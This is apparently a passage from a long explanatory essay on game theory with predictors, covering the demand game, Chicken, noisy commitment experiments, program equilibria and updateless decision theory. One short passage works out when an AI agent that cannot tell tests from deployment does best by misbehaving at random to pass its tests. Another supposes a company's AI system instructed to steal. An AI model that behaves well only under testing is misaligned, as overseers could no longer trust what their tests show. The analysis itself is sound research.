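- The first is right about every driver who stands firm and 80 per cent of those who swerve. Standing firm is worth 4 and swerving is worth 2.2.
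- The second is right about 80 per cent of drivers who stand firm and every driver who swerves. Standing firm is worth 1.2 and swerving is worth 2.

Both exceed the threshold of 13/15, but A should stand firm only against the first.

### Games in which accurate prediction helps both players

Prediction can also get both players out of a bad equilibrium. In *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, Brams and Kilgour (2017) study two-by-two games in which the predictor has no dominant strategy and is right with probability above 1/2. The other player knows this probability and knows that the predictor will act on its prediction, but does not know the prediction. Brams and Kilgour derive the threshold L/(L + G) in different notation.

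Of the 78 ordinal games, 57 have no outcome that is best for both players. In eight of these, Brams and Kilgour find a non-equilibrium outcome that both players rank at least second best and that good predictions can sustain. Five of the eight have no equilibrium without randomising. In the other three, the predicted player has a dominant strategy that leads to an equilibrium worse for both. If we treat the ranks as amounts of money, the predictor's accuracy, p, must exceed 1/2 in the five games and 3/4 in the three.

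One of the eight is the left/right, top/bottom game in the table, with A as the predictor. When B predicts A, A gets 3 and B gets 2. When A predicts B, A would answer left with top and right with bottom, so B plays left. A then gets 4 and B gets 3, so both are better off when A predicts B.

Brams and Kilgour apply one of the three games with a dominant strategy to the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, with Israel as the predictor. They assume that developing weapons without being attacked is worth 4 to Iran, refraining without being attacked 3, developing weapons and being attacked 2, and refraining but being attacked 1. Developing weapons is therefore Iran's dominant strategy. But if Israel attacks only when it predicts development, and its predictions are correct with probability p, refraining is worth 1 + 2p to Iran and developing is worth 4 − 2p. Refraining is better if p is greater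 than 3/4. Brams and Kilgour suggest that Iran knew how closely Israel and the United States could track its programme, and that this helped bring about the 2015 agreement.

They also reject Chicken as a model of the Cuban missile crisis. In their alternative, the United States would have preferred an air strike to a blockade if the Soviet Union had kept its missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union then does better by withdrawing them if the United States correctly predicts its choice more than half the time.

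These applications illustrate the theory but don't test it. The conclusions depend on rankings that Brams and Kilgour infer from the historical record, and nobody measured p in either dispute. The thresholds also depend on the sizes of the payoffs, even if their ranking stays the same. In one of the five games, raising the value of the predicted player's best outcome from 4 to 9 moves the threshold from 1/2 to 7/9.

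Unlike B in Chicken, the predictor in these eight games wants its accuracy to be known, because the other player cooperates only if it expects the predictor to be right. None of the eight is among the six games in which Brams found the paradox of omniscience. The Prisoner's Dilemma is in neither group, because its predictor defects whatever it predicts.

Brams and Kilgour also offer a rule for larger games with several equilibria and a perfect predictor. The predicted player should value each option by its payoff in the equilibrium that contains it or, if there are several, in the one the predictor likes best. It should then choose the option with the highest value, ignoring any that belong to no equilibrium. Among the numbers from 0 to 9 in the demand game, this rule selects 9. It gives no value for 10, because (10, 0) and (10, 10) are both equilibria and B gets nothing in either, so B prefers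 neither. In other games the rule can lower the predicted player's payoff, since an option outside every equilibrium may still give the highest payoff once the predictor has replied to it. The predicted player does well in the eight games above by choosing such an option.

### Bagwell's objection

All these calculations assume that B acts on its prediction even when it knows the prediction may be wrong. If B instead treats the prediction as one piece of evidence among others, it may act differently.

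Suppose one person in 1,000 writes 9 in the demand game and the rest write 5. B has a detector that identifies either number correctly 99 per cent of the time. Out of 100,000 people, 100 write 9, and the detector shows a 9 for 99 of them. But it also shows a 9 for 999 of the 99,900 people who write 5. So when B sees a 9, the chance that its opponent wrote 9 is only about 9 per cent. B expects about $4.55 from writing 5 and $1 from writing 1, so it writes 5. Someone who wrote 9 then gets nothing, even though the detector correctly identified the 9.

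The detector is 99 per cent accurate, but B's considered prediction is wrong about everyone who writes 9, so A would be wrong to treat this B as 99 per cent accurate in the deduction.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that noise can have this effect even if it is very slight. He considered a follower who observes the leader's move imperfectly, and concluded that any noise at all eliminates the first-mover advantage. The argument is easiest to follow in a similar game from an experiment by Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. Its payoffs in German marks are as follows, the leader's first:

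| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by copying the leader. If the follower can see the leader's move, the leader plays S and gets 4.80, because it would get only 3.20 by playing C. If they move simultaneously, the leader gets more from C whatever the follower does, so both play C.

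Now suppose the follower gets a signal that is right 99 per cent of the time, and is certain that the leader plays S. If the signal shows C, the follower concludes that the signal is wrong and plays S anyway. The leader can then get 6.40 by playing C, so it can't be certain to play S in equilibrium. If the follower is certain that the leader plays C, it also ignores the signal, but the leader has no reason to switch. In general, if the follower always has a unique best reply, the equilibria in which neither player randomises are the same as in the simultaneous game, however small the noise.

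This hurts A less in the demand game than in the game above. A's preferred outcome, (9, 1), is an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so it remains an equilibrium with noise. However, (5, 5) and (1, 9) also remain equilibria. If B is certain that A will write 5, it attributes any contrary signal to error and writes 5 every time, so A can do no better than write 5. A can no longer be sure that writing 9 will work, though it may work if B expects it.

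van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which the players randomise. His game always has one that is close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. In the game above with 1 per cent noise, the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. A signal of C is then equally likely to be a true report of a rare C and a false report of a common S. The follower is indifferent between its two replies and plays S about 49 per cent of the time after that signal. This leaves the leader indifferent too, with an average of about 4.78 marks, against 4.80 with perfect observation.

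*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) reaches a similar conclusion for games with more players. It sets aside games with special coincidences among their payoffs and finds that, in the rest, small noise always approximately preserves at least one of the outcomes that sequential reasoning supports under perfect observation. The demand game has such coincidences, because every failed bargain pays zero.

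So whether slight noise hurts the leader much depends on which equilibrium the players reach. Theory alone doesn't settle that, which is a reason to look at how people play.

### Experiments with hidden and noisy first moves

Huck and Müller ran their game with 120 economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The students played in three groups of 40, half of them as leaders, for five rounds against a different opponent each time. Followers in one group saw the leader's actual choice. Followers in the other two saw a signal of it, which was right 99 per cent of the time in one group and 90 per cent in the other. Students produced the noise by drawing numbered chips from an urn of 100. The experimenters wrote the signal on an envelope with the leader's real choice sealed inside, and the follower opened it only after replying. Another 22 students played ten rounds with the 90 per cent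 signal.

If Bagwell's prediction held, the leaders facing noise would learn to play C. They moved the other way:

| Accuracy of the signal | Leaders playing S in the first round | Leaders playing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99 per cent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90 per cent, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90 per cent, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

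The followers mostly treated the signal as the move itself. After a signal of S, they played C in only 16 of 212 cases, or 7.5 per cent. The rate was slightly higher, at 10.4 per cent, among followers who had actually seen an S. Leaders learned that followers would go along with an S and exploited this. Huck and Müller concluded that experienced players keep the advantage of moving first, and that they may be playing something close to van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. Huck and Müller had too few observations of followers who saw a C to test that part of the equilibrium properly.

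Choices in the group without noise did not stabilize in the same way. Huck and Müller attribute this to boredom, because the students understood the game after two rounds and some seemed to try the other option for a change.

This is encouraging for an A who wants to rely on a slightly unreliable B, at least if B is human. But the students knew that the signal came from a move the leader had already made, and people might be more sceptical of a forecast. Also, none of the students had to decide whether to trust their own ability to predict.

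Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004) studied a more extreme case, in which one player moves first but the other can't observe the move. In standard game theory, the timing of an unobserved move makes no difference, but the second mover may behave as if it could see the first move, an idea they call virtual observability. Earlier experiments had found that timing affects play, but in games where it could simply help the players settle on the first mover's favourite equilibrium. They therefore tested a coordination game in which the players agree on which equilibrium is best, as well as ultimatum bargaining. Timing had a small effect on behaviour in both games. An A who writes its number first and hides it might therefore get a small part of the leader's advantage even against a B with no special ability to predict.

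### When B has to pay for its prediction

So far, making predictions has not reduced B's payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) considers games in which one player can give up an amount c of its payoff to simulate the other. The simulator learns exactly what the other player will do and then makes its best reply.

If c is negative, meaning someone pays B to simulate, B always simulates and A becomes the Stackelberg leader. In Chicken, for example, this eliminates both the equilibrium that B prefers and the one in which both drivers randomise. Whether this hurts B depends on which equilibrium they would otherwise have reached, since B also does badly when both randomise.

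A cannot count on the leader's payoff if simulation costs even a cent. Suppose both players expect to write 5 in the demand game. B would learn nothing new from a simulation, so B doesn't pay for one. If A then switches to 9, B doesn't find out and still writes 5, so both get nothing. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the simulation cost c is zero or more, every equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium when B can simulate A. So A needs to know that B will predict A's number, not just that B could for a small fee.

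If B simulates only some of the time in equilibrium, the information B gains must be worth exactly what simulation costs. In one example, Alice can trust a company's AI system with $100,000. If the system cooperates, she and the company each make $25,000, but the company may have instructed it to steal everything. If Alice can't simulate the system, she keeps her money in the bank. If she can simulate it for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which the system steals 7 per cent of the time, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. On average, she makes $16,250 and the company makes $25,000.

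In zero-sum games such as matching pennies, simulation only ever favours the simulator. In the game below, it favours the simulated player, A, whose payoffs are listed first.

| | B plays U | B plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays L** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **A plays R** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, L is better for A whatever B does, so A plays L, B plays D, and B gets 2. If B always simulates, A would get 1 from L and 2 from R, so A plays R and B gets only 1. B would therefore be better off if it couldn't simulate, even though simulating is voluntary and may earn it a small subsidy.

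Easy simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two people could start a business together and earn 100 each, but one of them will keep the profits behind a password. If the other person can simulate the password holder's choice of password, that person can steal the money. The password holder foresees this and refuses to start the business.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that B can foresee the result of A's random choices, so B learns only their probabilities by simulating A. In the paper's version of the trust game, Bob sends a robot to ask Alice for a loan of $100,000. Cooperation earns each of them $20,000, but if the robot defects, Bob takes her $100,000.

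If Alice could foresee exactly what the robot would do, cheap simulation would make both her and Bob better off. If she can learn only how likely it is to cooperate, Bob can replace a fully reliable robot with one that cooperates just over 83.3 per cent of the time. Once Alice has paid to simulate this robot, she still expects a tiny profit from lending, so she lends, but the profit doesn't cover the cost of the simulation. Alice can foresee this, so she neither simulates nor lends.

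Bob can't cheat as often if Alice can also trust the robot partially, with smaller gains and losses. If the robot cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time, Alice prefers partial trust, which is worse for Bob. The game then has an equilibrium in which Bob usually sends a robot that cooperates about that often and both players profit, provided that simulation takes few enough resources.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (February 2026) looks at the problem from the position of the simulated player, who may face several tests and can't tell them from the real situation. In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent gets 10 for doing what it prefers and 1 for doing what its tester wants. The tester deploys the agent only if it behaves well in every test; otherwise the agent gets 0.

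Suppose the tester always runs n tests, and the agent misbehaves with probability q each time it chooses. It passes all the tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and if deployed it gets an average of 1 + 9q. With one test, the agent does best by misbehaving 4/9 of the time, which earns it about 2.78 on average, compared with 1 for always behaving well. More tests make misbehaviour less attractive, and with nine or more the agent does best by always behaving well.

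## When both players predict, or both reason this way

A's argument for writing 9 relies on facts about B's predictions and payoffs, but not on B's beliefs about A. If B has also heard that A predicts very well, B can likewise reason that A will foresee a 9 and write 1. Both players then write 9, the sum is 18, and neither gets anything.

Which premise fails depends on what the players foresaw. If each expected the other to write 1, each made its best reply to a wrong prediction, so premise 1 (that B has predicted whatever A writes) fails. If each foresaw the other's 9 and wrote 9 anyway, premise 1 holds but premise 2 fails, because the best reply to a 9 is 1. Either way, each player assumed that the other would adapt, and neither did. The drivers who crash in Gibbard's exchange with McClennen make the same mistake, since both act as if they moved first.

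A player can make this mistake without being confident that the other will write the lower number. Suppose A thinks B will write either 1 or 9. Writing 1 gets A $1 in both cases, and writing 9 gets A $9 if B writes 1 and nothing otherwise. So writing 9 pays more on average if A thinks the chance of B writing 1 is above 1/9. If each player writes 9 with probability 8/9 and 1 otherwise, neither can do better by changing strategy, but on average both write 9 and get nothing in 64 games out of 81.

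Two players who insist on proof avoid the collision. Recall the program that searches for ten proofs about how its opponent will respond, returns 9 if it finds them all, and otherwise returns 1. Suppose both players use it:

1. The two programs are mirror images, so if A's search succeeded, B's would succeed too, and both would return 9.
2. One of A's ten proofs would show that if A returns 9, B returns 1.
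3. That would be false, and a sound proof system proves nothing false. So neither search succeeds.

Both programs fall back on 1, and each player gets $1. If both fell back on 5, each would get $5, and each would still get $9 against the two-line B that runs its opponent. But a program that falls back on 5 gets nothing against an opponent that always writes 9, while one that falls back on 1 gets $1.

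If A knows that B reasons exactly as A does, A can use a simpler argument. B will settle on whatever number A settles on, so B's response function is the copycat's and A does best by writing 5. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed this kind of reasoning in 1983 and called it superrationality. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) stresses that the two players are only applying the same logic to the same assumptions, with no telepathy involved. But A needs to know that B reasons like A, and B's accuracy is no evidence of that. The program in Soares and Fallenstein's story predicts the human perfectly but reasons quite differently.

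### When two perfect predictors can coexist

Suppose A and B each predict the other's number correctly. This alone excludes none of the 121 pairs they could write, since two players who both write 9 may each have predicted the other's 9. If each also makes a best reply to its prediction, only the game's twelve equilibria remain, so A still can't tell whether to expect (9, 1), (5, 5) or (1, 9).

In matching pennies, A wins if the two sides match and B wins if they differ, so no pair of choices is consistent with both players predicting perfectly and playing to win. If both show heads, B loses, but B would have foreseen A's heads and shown tails. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A loses, but A would have foreseen B's tails and shown tails too. The other two pairs fail in the same way. So if someone tells A that both players predict each other's side perfectly and will both act on their predictions,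 A can reject the claim as contradictory without examining any track record.

The contradiction disappears if both players toss their coins and neither can foresee the results. Each can then be right about the other's probabilities without being able to use that knowledge to win more often.

### Agents that act against predictions

A player who can work out what someone has predicted about it can do the opposite. Logicians call this diagonalization. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2012) describes an agent that simulates its predictor and, if the simulation produces a prediction, does something else. Someone could write such an agent for any predictor, so no predictor is right about every agent. Turing's proof about the halting problem uses the same construction.

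This doesn't prevent B from being right about A. To diagonalize, A must know how B works and have enough computing power to anticipate B's conclusion, and the human in the original story has neither. Even a successful diagonalizer need not make B wrong. Vladimir_Nesov points out that some predictors are correct by construction, and diagonalizing against them may only cause them to make no prediction. For example, a predictor that outputs only what it can soundly prove would never find a proof about such an agent.

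A would want to diagonalize in matching pennies, where it wins by showing whatever B shows. In the demand game this would be a mistake, because A can get $9 only if B's prediction is correct. Suppose A computes B's prediction and diagonalizes. If B predicted 9, A writes 1 and gets $1. If B predicted anything from 0 to 8, A writes 9 and gets nothing, because B has written at least 2.

Some agents diagonalize against their own proofs, like the one described earlier that takes any action it proves it won't take. If its proof system is sound, no such proof exists, so the agent never applies this rule.

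Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, asks whether an agent needs such a rule. For each action, his agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order that it knows and records the first one for which it can prove "if I take this action, I get this payoff". It uses an oracle that determines which statements are provable. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

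Suppose such an agent plays the demand game against the two-line B and is choosing between 1 and 9. The order of its search determines how much it gets:

- *It checks $1 first for writing 1, and $0 first for writing 9.* If the agent could prove that it won't write 9, it could also prove that writing 9 pays $0, and it would record that payoff. It would then write 1, since that pays $1. So if it is provable that the agent won't write 9, it won't. The proof system can establish this too, and by Löb's theorem it then proves that the agent won't write 9. The agent gets $1.
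- *It checks $9 first for both.* This is the safeguard of looking for the best outcome first. A proof that the agent won't write 9 would lead it to write 9 (if it prefers 9 in a tie), so a sound system contains no such proof. The agent gets $9.

Benson-Tilsen proves that if an agent of this kind knows only which actions and payoffs are possible, only a search that starts with the highest possible payoff for every action guarantees it the best available outcome. Such a search has the same effect as the rule of taking any action the agent has proved it won't take, known as "playing chicken with the universe". He finds this rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and because it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. If the agent reasons with probabilities instead of proofs, the obvious counterpart is to take any action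 that has probability 0, but he warns that this may raise the action's probability only to something infinitesimal.

### Unpredictable acts with predictable consequences

Vladimir_Nesov argues that an agent can hide its choice from itself and still keep some of the benefits of being predictable, because "A writes 9" and "if A writes 9, B writes 1" are different statements. A only has to keep the first unprovable until it has decided, and it can use the second to decide. Similarly, two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can reach mutual cooperation if each can prove that the other will cooperate if it does and defect if it doesn't. If both also hid these conditional statements, they would find it harder to cooperate.

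He suggests using the distinction in the "agent simulates predictor" problem, where a powerful agent works out what a weak predictor did, takes both boxes, and so finds the opaque box empty. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if it proves that the agent will take one box. The agent adopts the rule of taking both boxes if it proves within its first M steps that the box is full. If the predictor's proofs are sound, the box is full only if the agent takes one box, so the agent can't have found an early proof that the box is full. The agent may still prove early that the box will be full *if* it takes one box, and act on that.

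In the comments, Wei Dai objected that a sufficiently long search would always reveal what was in the box, because the agent could trace the predictor's whole run. Vladimir_Nesov replied that the agent decides before it gets that far. Dai also asked how an agent would know which parts of the world it should keep unpredictable, and the post doesn't answer this. The post also lists proving that the agent and the predictor would both behave as intended as an open problem, so the proposal is promising but incomplete.

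### Fourny's equilibrium

Fourny asks what two players would do if each predicted the other perfectly in every possible world. He builds on Dupuy's two assumptions, mentioned earlier, and states them for both players:

- *Necessary Knowledge of Strategies.* Both players know the outcome in advance, and if the outcome had been different, they would have known that instead.
- *Necessary Rationality.* Both players are rational, and would still have been rational if either had chosen differently.

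The first assumption requires tracking from both players, so it is stronger than requiring their predictions to be right in the actual game. Fourny also assumes that the players don't randomise and are never indifferent between two outcomes.

He then eliminates outcomes in rounds:

1. For each of a player's options, find its lowest payoff among the outcomes that remain.
2. Take the highest of these figures. It is the amount the player can guarantee itself.
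3. Remove every outcome that gives either player less than its guaranteed amount.
4. Repeat with the outcomes that remain, ignoring any option that has none left.

If a single outcome survives, Fourny calls it the *perfectly transparent equilibrium*. He proves that a game has at most one, and that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 1 if only one player defects), each player can guarantee itself 2 by defecting. This removes the two outcomes in which one player gets 1. In the two outcomes that remain, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 2, so each player can now guarantee itself 3 by cooperating. This removes mutual defection, so both players cooperate.

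In this version of Chicken, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 1 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. Each driver can guarantee at least 2 by swerving, so the first round eliminates the crash. Standing firm then gives a driver 4 in every remaining outcome, so the second round eliminates any outcome that gives either driver less than 4. No outcome gives both drivers 4, so none remain, and the game has no perfectly transparent equilibrium.

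The procedure also removes every pair in the demand game if the players can write only the numbers from 1 to 9. Each can guarantee itself $1 by writing 1, which removes the 36 pairs that sum to more than 10. In the 45 pairs that remain, writing 9 always pays $9. No pair pays $9 to both players, so the procedure removes these pairs too. The demand game contains ties, which the theory excludes, but breaking them with tiny changes to the payoffs doesn't alter this result. If the players can also write 0 and 10, and the ties are left unbroken, neither player can guarantee itself more than $0 and the procedure removes no pairs.

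The table below compares these results with the ordinary equilibria in which neither player randomises. The last row is the top/bottom, left/right game in which Brams's omniscient B limits A to a payoff of 3 and gets only 2, although both players would prefer the outcome of top and left.

| Game | Guaranteed in round 1 | Guaranteed in round 2 | Fourny's equilibrium | Ordinary equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
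| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 each | 3 each | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| Chicken | 2 each | 4 each | None | One swerves (two equilibria) |
| Demand game, numbers 1 to 9 | $1 each | $9 each | None | Nine pairs that sum to 10 |
| Brams's game | 2 each | 4 for A, 2 for B | Top and left (4, 3) | None |

The two methods disagree in all four games. In Brams's game, B prefers to answer top with right, which would leave A with 1. Fourny's procedure removes that outcome because A would have foreseen it and could have guaranteed 2 by playing bottom. If both players meet Fourny's assumptions, they reach the outcome that one omniscient player can't reach alone.

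The argument for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same form. Suppose A cooperates and B is thinking of defecting. Defecting is B's best reply in the ordinary sense, but Fourny excludes it because A would have foreseen it and wouldn't have cooperated. A causal decision theorist will object that this is a fact about A, and that it gives B no reason to turn down a higher payoff if A has in fact cooperated. Fourny answers that two choices can be dependent without a causal link between them, so B should compare mutual cooperation with what would have happened if A had foreseen B's defection.

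Fourny adds that the players only need to *believe* his two assumptions to choose as he describes, since their beliefs determine their choices. This makes the theory easier to apply to real people, but a player whose beliefs are false may cooperate with someone who defects.

The missing equilibrium in Chicken also matters for A's deduction. In Chicken and the demand game, both players can predict each other correctly if they only have to be right about what actually happens. But they can't both track each other and both be rational in Fourny's sense, because each would then be entitled to the larger share. Under Hofstadter's rule, both drivers should swerve, but Fourny rejects this outcome because, with the crash ruled out, each driver would rather stand firm. Missing equilibria are fairly common. Of 12 million three-by-three games that researchers tested, about 3 million had no perfectly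 transparent equilibrium.

### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program and then chooses a move. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that we can analyse the choice of programs as an ordinary game. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

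The simplest cooperative program in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the one mentioned earlier, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In the demand game, each player could submit a program that writes an agreed number if the opponent's code is exactly what they agreed on, and otherwise writes 10, so that a player who submits anything else gets nothing. These programs can sustain (5, 5) and (9, 1), but also the wasteful (2, 3) and even (9, 9). According to Fourny, program equilibria can produce any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. That amount is zero in the demand game, so all 121 pairs qualify, and letting the players read each other's code doesn't determine who gets the larger share.

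Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two approaches that are less fragile than exact matching and still avoid the endless loop that occurs when two programs run each other.

The first uses proofs. Each program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It looks as if each must wait for the other, but Löb's theorem gets them started:

1. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate.
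2. If X is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates. X is then true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 by reading the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, X is provable. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

The programs needn't share any code, and they never run each other. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that such programs cooperate even if they search only proofs up to some finite length, provided that the limit is large enough (reported in Hutter, 2021, *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*).

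We can adapt the idea to the demand game with a program that writes its chosen number if it can prove that the opponent's number leaves room for it, and otherwise writes 10. Two programs that ask for 5 both get it. A program that asks for 9 gets it if the other asks for 1. If both ask for 9, neither can prove that the other will write 1, because each can write only 9 or 10, so both write 10 and get nothing.

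The second approach uses simulation. A program called εGroundedFairBot cooperates without looking at its opponent 1 per cent of the time. The other 99 per cent of the time, it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move. If two of these programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Each simulation has a 1 per cent chance of ending the chain, so the chain stops after 100 runs on average. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies it, so both programs cooperate.

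With the payoffs used above, each player then gets 3. A player who submits a program that always defects gets 4 only when the opponent cooperates without simulating the program, and 2 otherwise, for an average of 2.02. A program can't gain by behaving better in the simulation, because it receives the same inputs there as in the real game.

If a simulator in the demand game writes its best reply instead of copying, the move that ends the chain matters a lot. For example, a program might write a fixed number 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise run its opponent and write 10 minus the result.

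| A's fixed number | B's fixed number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Always 5 and 5 |
| 9 | 1 | Always 9 and 1 |
| 9 | 9 | Each writes 9 about half the time and 1 otherwise |

In the last case, the numbers alternate between 9 and 1 along each chain, and A's and B's chains end at random and independently. The players collide about a quarter of the time and average about $2.75 each. The small chance of stopping ends the regress, but the programmers still have to choose compatible fixed numbers. None of these pairs is a program equilibrium, because any player, except perhaps one who already gets $9, can do better by submitting a program that always writes 9, which collects $9 at least 99 per cent of the time against such a simulator.

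### Learning to play against a transparent opponent

Hutter tested whether programs could learn to cooperate in this way without a designer choosing the rule for them. Two learning programs repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, adjusting their strategies after each round. Each could simulate how the other would play against it, but at least 0.1 per cent of the time it had to choose without doing so. Each scored 30 if both cooperated. If only one defected, the defector scored 40 and the other 0. If both defected, each scored 10 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and −30 in Chicken, where defecting means going straight.

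Learners that could simulate each other still ended up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma when their updates treated the opponent's strategy as fixed. Learners that accounted for how the opponent would update did much better. After 1,000 updates, the two players averaged about 29.2 and 28.7, close to the 30 available from full cooperation. Their strategies resembled εGroundedFairBot, in that both almost always cooperated if they had simulated the other cooperating.

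Chicken was harder, because each learner could try to steer the other towards swerving. Hutter varied the size of the update step each learner assumed its opponent would take. Looking further ahead, by assuming a larger step, did not guarantee a win. With one learning method, a learner that assumed a step of 3 averaged 33 to its opponent's 9.8 when the opponent assumed a step of 1, and 39.4 to 1 when the opponent assumed a step of 10.

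The worst results came when both learners assumed large steps and used a simplified calculation of how the opponent would respond. The calculation implied that going straight would make the other learner swerve, so both could end up going straight.

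## How a predictor can refuse to give way

In the demand game, A gets $9 only because B settles for the remaining dollar. Kovařík and colleagues build this behaviour into their model by assuming that a simulator who learns the other player's action always makes its best reply. They note that this limits the scope of their results, because it rules out a simulator who carries out a threat to refuse a bad bargain. If B could decide in advance how to respond to a demand for $9, it might decide not to give way.

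### The rock marked "$9"

Vladimir_Nesov dismissed Slepnev's puzzle in 2010 as one about a rock marked "$9". Nobody can get more than a dollar out of such a rock, so he saw nothing surprising in B's result. He made the same objection to "agent simulates predictor", the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can work out what a weaker predictor did. Slepnev wasn't satisfied with the objection in that case. He thought nobody yet fully understood the implications of the fact that a human can win there and UDT can't. Nesov replied that the human and the UDT agent face unrelated problems, and that an agent should consider only what follows from its own choice in the situation it is in. The same reply would apply to the demand game, where the human faces an opponent who will give way and the superintelligence faces one who has asked for 9.

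Wei Dai, who rejected the comparison with a rock about 13 years later, traced A's 9 to a flaw in B. B is not logically updateless, which means that it adjusts its choice to facts it has already computed. Whatever A decides, B will simulate A, take the result as given and make its best reply, so A should write 9.

Nesov is right that once B faces a 9 that nothing can change, B does best to write 1. But if A wrote 9 *because* B gives way, a B that didn't give way would have faced a smaller number. So the dispute depends on whether a different policy for B would have changed A's number, and A knows very little about B's policy in the original story. The human in Soares and Fallenstein's version has only heard that the program is a very powerful predictor. That human would write 9 against any program with the same reputation, including one that refuses to give way, in which case neither player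 would get anything. Nesov's rock describes that human reasonably well, while Dai's description fits an A who has found out how B responds, perhaps by reading B's code.

### Choosing a policy before learning A's number

UDT already chooses a policy without adjusting to what the agent has observed. But B learns A's number by computing it, not by observing it. If B finishes that computation before comparing policies, it will already know that A writes 9, and any policy that answers a 9 with a 1 will look best. A logically updateless B would compare policies earlier, while A's number could still depend on B's policy.

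Suppose B holds out for 5, meaning that it makes its best reply if A writes 5 or less and writes 5 if A writes anything higher. An A who knows this does best to write 5. But B could hold out for 9 in the same way, and then an A who knows this does best to write 1. So logical updatelessness doesn't necessarily lead to an even split, and may just reverse which player gets the larger share.

Holding out costs B money if A doesn't respond to B's policy. Suppose a fraction q of B's opponents learn the policy and choose their best response to it, while the rest write 9 regardless. If B always gives way, everyone writes 9 and B earns $1 a game. If B holds out for 5, it earns 5q on average, which is better than giving way if q is greater than 1/5. If it holds out for 9, it earns 9q, which is better than giving way if q is greater than 1/9. These averages assume that the opponents who respond to B's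 policy will accept $1 when B holds out for 9. If more than 4/9 of them would rather have nothing, B does better to hold out for 5 than for 9.

B also has to choose its policy at the right moment. abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, suggested how an agent might do this with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs:

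1. The agent runs the inductor for a short time, which yields rough probabilities.
2. It uses them to choose a policy, which is a program that takes later and better probabilities as its input and returns an act.
3. It runs the inductor for much longer and does what the policy prescribes.

In the demand game, B might think for a second, choose a policy, and then spend an hour simulating A. After one second, B doesn't know A's number but may already know that A reasons about predictors. That would be enough for B to see that a policy of giving way encourages A to demand 9.

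The method also handles "agent simulates predictor". If the agent chooses its policy early enough, the predictor can follow that part of the agent's reasoning and respond to it, so the agent chooses to take one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it predicts at least a 95 per cent chance that the agent will take one box, the agent can add almost $50 to its average winnings by taking one box just over 95 per cent of the time and both boxes otherwise.

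abramdemski nevertheless calls policy selection a "dirty trick", because it gives no principled answer to how long the first stage should last. If the agent chooses too early, its beliefs are still chaotic. If it chooses too late, it already knows the fact it was supposed to ignore. Richard_Ngo asked in the comments whether the agent could use an even earlier stage to settle how to use the first one, but the agent would then need to know how long that earlier stage should last.

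Timing is especially difficult in the demand game because the simpler A is, the sooner B learns A's number. If A's reasoning fits into three lines, B may work out within its first second that A's number is 9. B would have to choose its policy before then, when it knows even less about the game.

According to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the method also fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows the bridge up only if the agent crosses as an experiment. The agent eventually finds an argument, based on Löb's theorem, that crossing would be a disaster, and from then on it crosses only as an experiment. Shortening the first stage only delays this. abramdemski had not checked the proof in detail but was fairly sure of the result. The post also leaves open how two agents that both choose policies this way would play against each other,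 especially if they choose at different times.

### Not simulating, or not using the result

B could avoid all this by not simulating A. In the discussion of Slepnev's list, a reader suggested this for "agent simulates predictor". If the agent can see that predicting the predictor would lead it to take both boxes and lose, it could decide without making that prediction. Slepnev answered that the challenge was to find a general theory that would do this automatically. The existing formal versions of UDT included no concept of "stop thinking".

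If B writes 5 without simulating A, it gives up the benefits of prediction. It gets $5 against an opponent who writes 3, when it could have had $7. And if A hasn't heard that B has stopped predicting, A still writes 9 and B gets nothing.

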